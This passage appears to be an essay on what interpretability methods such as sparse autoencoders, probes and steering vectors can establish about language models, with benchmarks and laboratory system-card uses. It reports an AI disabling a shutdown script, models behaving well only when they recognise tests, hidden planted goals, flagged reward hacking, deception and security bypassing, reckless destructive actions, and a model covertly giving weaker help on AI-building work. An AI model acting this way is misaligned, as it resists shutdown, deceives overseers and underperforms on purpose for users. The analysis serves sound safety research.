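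Finding one representation of deception is enough to show that a model represents it, even if the description of the model is otherwise incomplete. A claim that a concept is absent fails if the description misses a single relevant item. SAEs miss a good deal, and Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) reports that their approximation error shows no sign of going away.

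An SAE can explain a high share of the variance and still miss the concept that matters. Suppose a concept is active on one token in a million and contributes a vector as long as a typical activation. It then accounts for about a millionth of the variance, so an SAE that explains 99% of the variance could miss ten thousand such concepts.

Claiming that a capability has been removed requires completeness, because networks often have several routes to the same output. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues note that if changing a set of components changes the output, that set can influence the behaviour, but other sets may also be able to produce it. Networks can also compensate for a deleted part, which Google DeepMind lists among the obstacles to complete reverse-engineering. A convincing test of removal therefore has to include an attempt to recover the capability.

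Auditing games provide the closest thing to evidence of completeness for hidden goals. Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked researchers who didn't know the goal to find it. Results like these can give some support to a claim that a model has no hidden goal. For example, if auditors find 90% of planted goals and never report one that isn't there, an audit that finds nothing lowers the odds of a hidden goal tenfold.

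That calculation assumes that real goals are as easy to find as planted ones. Google DeepMind praises the experiment but warns that the auditors had a dataset containing some of the documents that instilled the goal, so they could sometimes solve the task with a clever text search. Nobody would have such documents for a goal that arose by accident.

### Three levels of causal claim

The five claims also need different kinds of causal evidence. Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels, and Joshi, Mueller and colleagues apply them to a model's refusal of harmful requests.

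| Level | Question about refusal | What a positive result supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations at this layer predict whether the model refuses? | A probe can read refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does replacing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal on the tested prompts | This is the refusal mechanism, or it will stop new jailbreaks |
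| Counterfactual | A jailbreak worked on one prompt. Which change to the activations would have made the model refuse? | The change would have worked on that run | It would work on other prompts |

Evidence at one level doesn't establish a claim at the next. For example, if an early layer triggers refusal by one route and writes a copy of the same signal elsewhere, the copy predicts refusal perfectly, but replacing it doesn't affect whether the model refuses.

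A monitor needs only the first level, so the copy would be enough for as long as it lasts. Further training could remove it, because the model's behaviour doesn't depend on it. Steering needs the second level. The claim that a component was necessary for a refusal is counterfactual, because it is about what would have happened on the same run without that component.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues argue that most counterfactual claims in interpretability rest on interventions. A true counterfactual, they say, requires inferring the unobserved factors behind a particular run and holding them fixed, which calls for a structural model. This seems too strict for raw activations, since someone with full access to a network can save the random seed, rerun the prompt and change one activation. But the difficulty returns for questions about concepts, such as what else in the activation would have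 been different if the model had considered the request harmful. Answering such questions requires a causal model of the concepts, and of the four definitions, only the one based on causal variables includes such a model.

Even at the right level, the answer may not be unique. Two steering vectors can each raise the refusal rate by the same amount but differ in all their other effects.

#### An audit of 186 claims

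The same paper also examines how often researchers' wording goes beyond their evidence, using 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals published between 2021 and 2026. For each claim, Claude Opus 4.5 recorded the level the method can establish and the level the wording implies. For example, a paper that swaps activations and then reports "the circuit" for a task has evidence at the second level but wording at the third.

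Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 53.5% were worded above the level of their evidence, with a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 63%. The gap was one level for 76 claims and two levels for 23. In a typical two-level gap, a probe succeeds and the paper concludes that the model "encodes" the concept. The rate of overstatement was about the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't explain it. The average rate was 64% for papers on circuit discovery and 35% for applied papers.

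The headline figure is uncertain for several reasons. The papers were not a random sample. The scoring ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted as "encodes". When seven language models repeated the classification, they agreed unanimously on the level of the wording for only 34% of claims, and the overall agreement score of 0.56 was below the preset threshold of 0.6. Opus 4.5 itself found gaps in only 41.9% of claims when given a fixed prompt.

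The rate also depends on how ordinary words are interpreted. If "the circuit" and a few conventional verbs don't count as strong claims, it falls to 47.0%. The audit's codebook puts "encodes" at the third level, but the checklist the paper recommends to other researchers treats "X encodes Y" as a statement of association. By that checklist, a successful probe described with "encodes" has no gap. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues themselves warn against citing the rate as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy. The audit is better evidence that readers can't tell from a word like "encodes" which claim a paper is making.

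### The case for ignoring canonical concepts

Many researchers doubt that any of this is necessary. Google DeepMind's interpretability team used to aim to reverse-engineer networks completely, but now recommends a pragmatic approach, one of six research orientations that Barez and colleagues distinguish. Under this approach, researchers pick a goal that matters for safety, then a task on today's models that serves as a proxy for it. Success on the task should change their minds about progress towards the goal. They try the simplest methods first, and it doesn't matter whether a method finds the model's one true set of concepts.

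The team's main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. On Anthropic's existing alignment tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0% because it had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness from the activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAE latents did not beat it. The researchers could do this without knowing whether the vector was the model's unique concept of being tested.

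The team makes a similar argument from its own work on SAEs, which took up much of 2024. It learned little from improving reconstruction and sparsity, because nobody knew how much a lower but non-zero error mattered. It learned more from practical tasks. For instance, it had predicted that probes built on a few interpretable latents would generalise better to new kinds of input, and this was mostly false.

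In another investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. The investigation required neither access to activations nor a theory of concepts.

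This is a strong case, and the Sonnet audit's result mattered for a real decision. But the audit depends on the second claim in the table, that steering changed only evaluation awareness. If the vector also contained something related to misbehaviour, subtracting the vector could have caused part of the 8%. Google DeepMind raises this possibility but thinks it unlikely.

The post also reports that Jack Lindsey, whose team did the work at Anthropic, found several vectors that completely stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested but did not lead it to blackmail anyone, while others did. Stopping these mentions therefore didn't determine a unique vector to use, and the choice affected the conclusion about the model's alignment.

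The team behind the pragmatic approach also says openly that it is abandoning the goal of complete reverse-engineering, and it expects to do useful work with partial understanding. That may well be the best use of researchers' time, but it means the approach can support claims about what a model does or contains much better than claims about what it lacks.

### SAE latents against simpler methods

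If SAEs are judged by their performance on tasks, they have to be compared with simpler methods on the same tasks. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for monitoring in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page, and trained probes on Gemma-2-9B. For each SAE probe, they chose the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. The baselines used the model's raw activations and included ordinary logistic regression, nearest neighbours and small neural networks.

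Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a practitioner who chooses the best method on validation data, and tested whether adding SAE probes to the available methods improved the result on test data. This avoided the unfairness of picking the best of many SAE probes after seeing the test results. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes didn't help with scarce or unbalanced data either, and in a direct comparison with logistic regression they had no advantage when some labels were wrong.

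The most relevant test for the fifth claim used eight datasets in which the test inputs differed from the training inputs, for example in language. Logistic regression generally did better than the SAE probe, partly because some of the latents chosen for the probe were only accidentally related to the task. For example, a probe for the phrase "living room" used one latent for mentions of living rooms and another for objects in scientific experiments. Keeping only the latent whose description sounded most relevant improved two of the three probes examined, but only by 0.02 and 0.05 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

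*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting and steering concepts in two Gemma-2 models. It took 500 concepts per layer from published descriptions of SAE latents, which should have favoured SAEs. For detection, guessing again scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. For steering, a language model judged whether the output contained the concept, followed the user's instruction and was fluent, and the combined score runs from 0 to 2.

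| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the concept's description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
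| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but steered worse than an SAE latent, so success at detection is little evidence that a method steers well. Using labelled examples to choose the SAE latent greatly improved detection but slightly reduced the steering score. The detection test was also fairly easy, since counting words did almost as well as the better SAE latents.

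A high steering score in *AxBench* does not establish that steering changes only one behaviour. Steering could produce fluent text that includes the concept and follows the instruction while also making the model more likely to deceive, and the score would not measure that change.

SAEs have since done better on the benchmark. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled latents by matching their activity to users' tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They also selected latents for their effect on the output and chose a separate steering strength for each. These latents came close to LoRA but remained behind prompting. The pipeline keeps only the 50 best matches between latents and tags, so the result shows that some latents steer well, but it is less helpful to someone who needs a latent for one particular concept, such as deception.

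The evidence on removing capabilities is also mixed. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a study by Farrell and colleagues in which fixing the values of related SAE latents was less effective than simpler methods at making a model unlearn knowledge about bioweapons. They also cite Karvonen and colleagues, who found that deleting latents worked better than the alternatives at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns, when labelled data were scarce. Google DeepMind still values SAEs for discovering things nobody was looking for, such as a model's internal record of which people and places it has information about, but recommends building a dataset once researchers know what they are looking for.

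#### Does transfer need identifiable concepts?

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues reply that the pragmatic view still assumes identifiability, which it was meant to avoid, because success on a stand-in task is informative about the real goal only if it rules out internal explanations that would also succeed on the task but fail on the goal. They see the poor results of SAE probes on changed inputs as an example, since the training data hadn't determined which latents should generalise.

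If all the enthusiastic texts in a training set are about science and all the hostile ones are about sport, probes for sentiment and for topic are equally accurate, even on held-out data with the same pattern.

But the goal requires only that every explanation compatible with the evidence give the same answer on the new inputs, even if the explanations disagree about the concepts. In the 30-degree example, every rotated set of latents leads to the same retrained monitor. In the example with science and sport, knowing the true coordinates would not be enough, because the labels would fit both of them. It would still show that there are two candidates and which kind of text can distinguish them.

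Lack of identifiability is also an incomplete explanation of the SAE results. It can explain why a probe fails to transfer, but not why the SAE probe did worse on the same changed inputs than ordinary logistic regression on raw activations, which has no guarantee about concepts either.

### How laboratories have used these methods

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) was the company's first to include mechanistic interpretability in its safety evaluations. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that SAE latents related to evaluations became more active during post-training, and that the researchers also steered along such latents. The rising activity supports a claim about detection, but only the steering provides evidence about whether evaluation awareness affected behaviour.

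In February 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 described SAE features, attribution graphs (diagrams of how features influence one another and the output) and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations) as practical tools for investigating behaviour. Investigation is the least demanding use. Researchers can use a latent to decide where to look without a uniqueness guarantee, because they can check what they find by other means.

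Anthropic published its *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to *Section 4b*, an unofficial summary of the card, an automated pipeline monitored samples of the model's training transcripts using SAE features for reward hacking, deception, evaluation awareness and distress. A companion page, *White-Box Interpretability*, adds that the pipeline flagged transcripts with activations at the 99th percentile and found episodes of strategic manipulation and of bypassing security.

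These findings support claims that such episodes occurred, since anyone can read the flagged transcripts. They would hold even if the latent had the wrong name. The pipeline can't show that the transcripts it didn't flag were harmless. A percentile cutoff also flags the most extreme cases whether the behaviour is common or rare, so the number of flags doesn't measure how often it happens.

In the same assessment, steering with vectors for positive emotional tone made destructive actions more frequent, and steering with vectors for negative tone made them less frequent. This is interventional evidence that the vectors influence the behaviour, but not that they influence only that behaviour. Yalvaçer, in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, describes a use closer to the Sonnet audit, in which Anthropic looked in the activations for evaluation awareness that the model didn't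 express, then suppressed it to see whether behaviour changed. The result supports a conclusion about untested behaviour only to the extent that the suppression affected only evaluation awareness.

In June, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 stated that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. If the evidence is that certain representations are active during the actions, it shows only an association between the actions and representations that have been labeled as awareness. Interventions are needed to determine whether the model acts despite the awareness or whether the awareness plays no part in the decision.

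Google has worked on probes for monitoring Gemini in production. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues cite the paper on these probes, by Kramár and colleagues, as a good example of careful wording. The paper reports both a successful deployment and failures to generalise, and it makes no claim about what Gemini represents. The deployment supports the first claim for the kinds of input on which the probes have passed their tests.

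The most ambitious use of steering was in a public product. At its launch in June, Claude Fable 5 was designed to give less effective help with building highly capable AI, such as designing training infrastructure. *Behold Mythos!* (2026), a DeepLearning.AI article, quotes the system card as listing steering vectors, modified prompts and fine-tuning among the methods, and says that the model did not notify users.

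This use required steering to affect only one kind of work, because a user who got a worse answer to an unrelated question could not have known why. Steering a model during use also leaves the capability in its weights. After strong criticism, Anthropic changed the system within 48 hours, according to the commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*. Requests that trigger the safeguard now go visibly to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. This rerouting doesn't depend on any assumption about what a steering vector changes.
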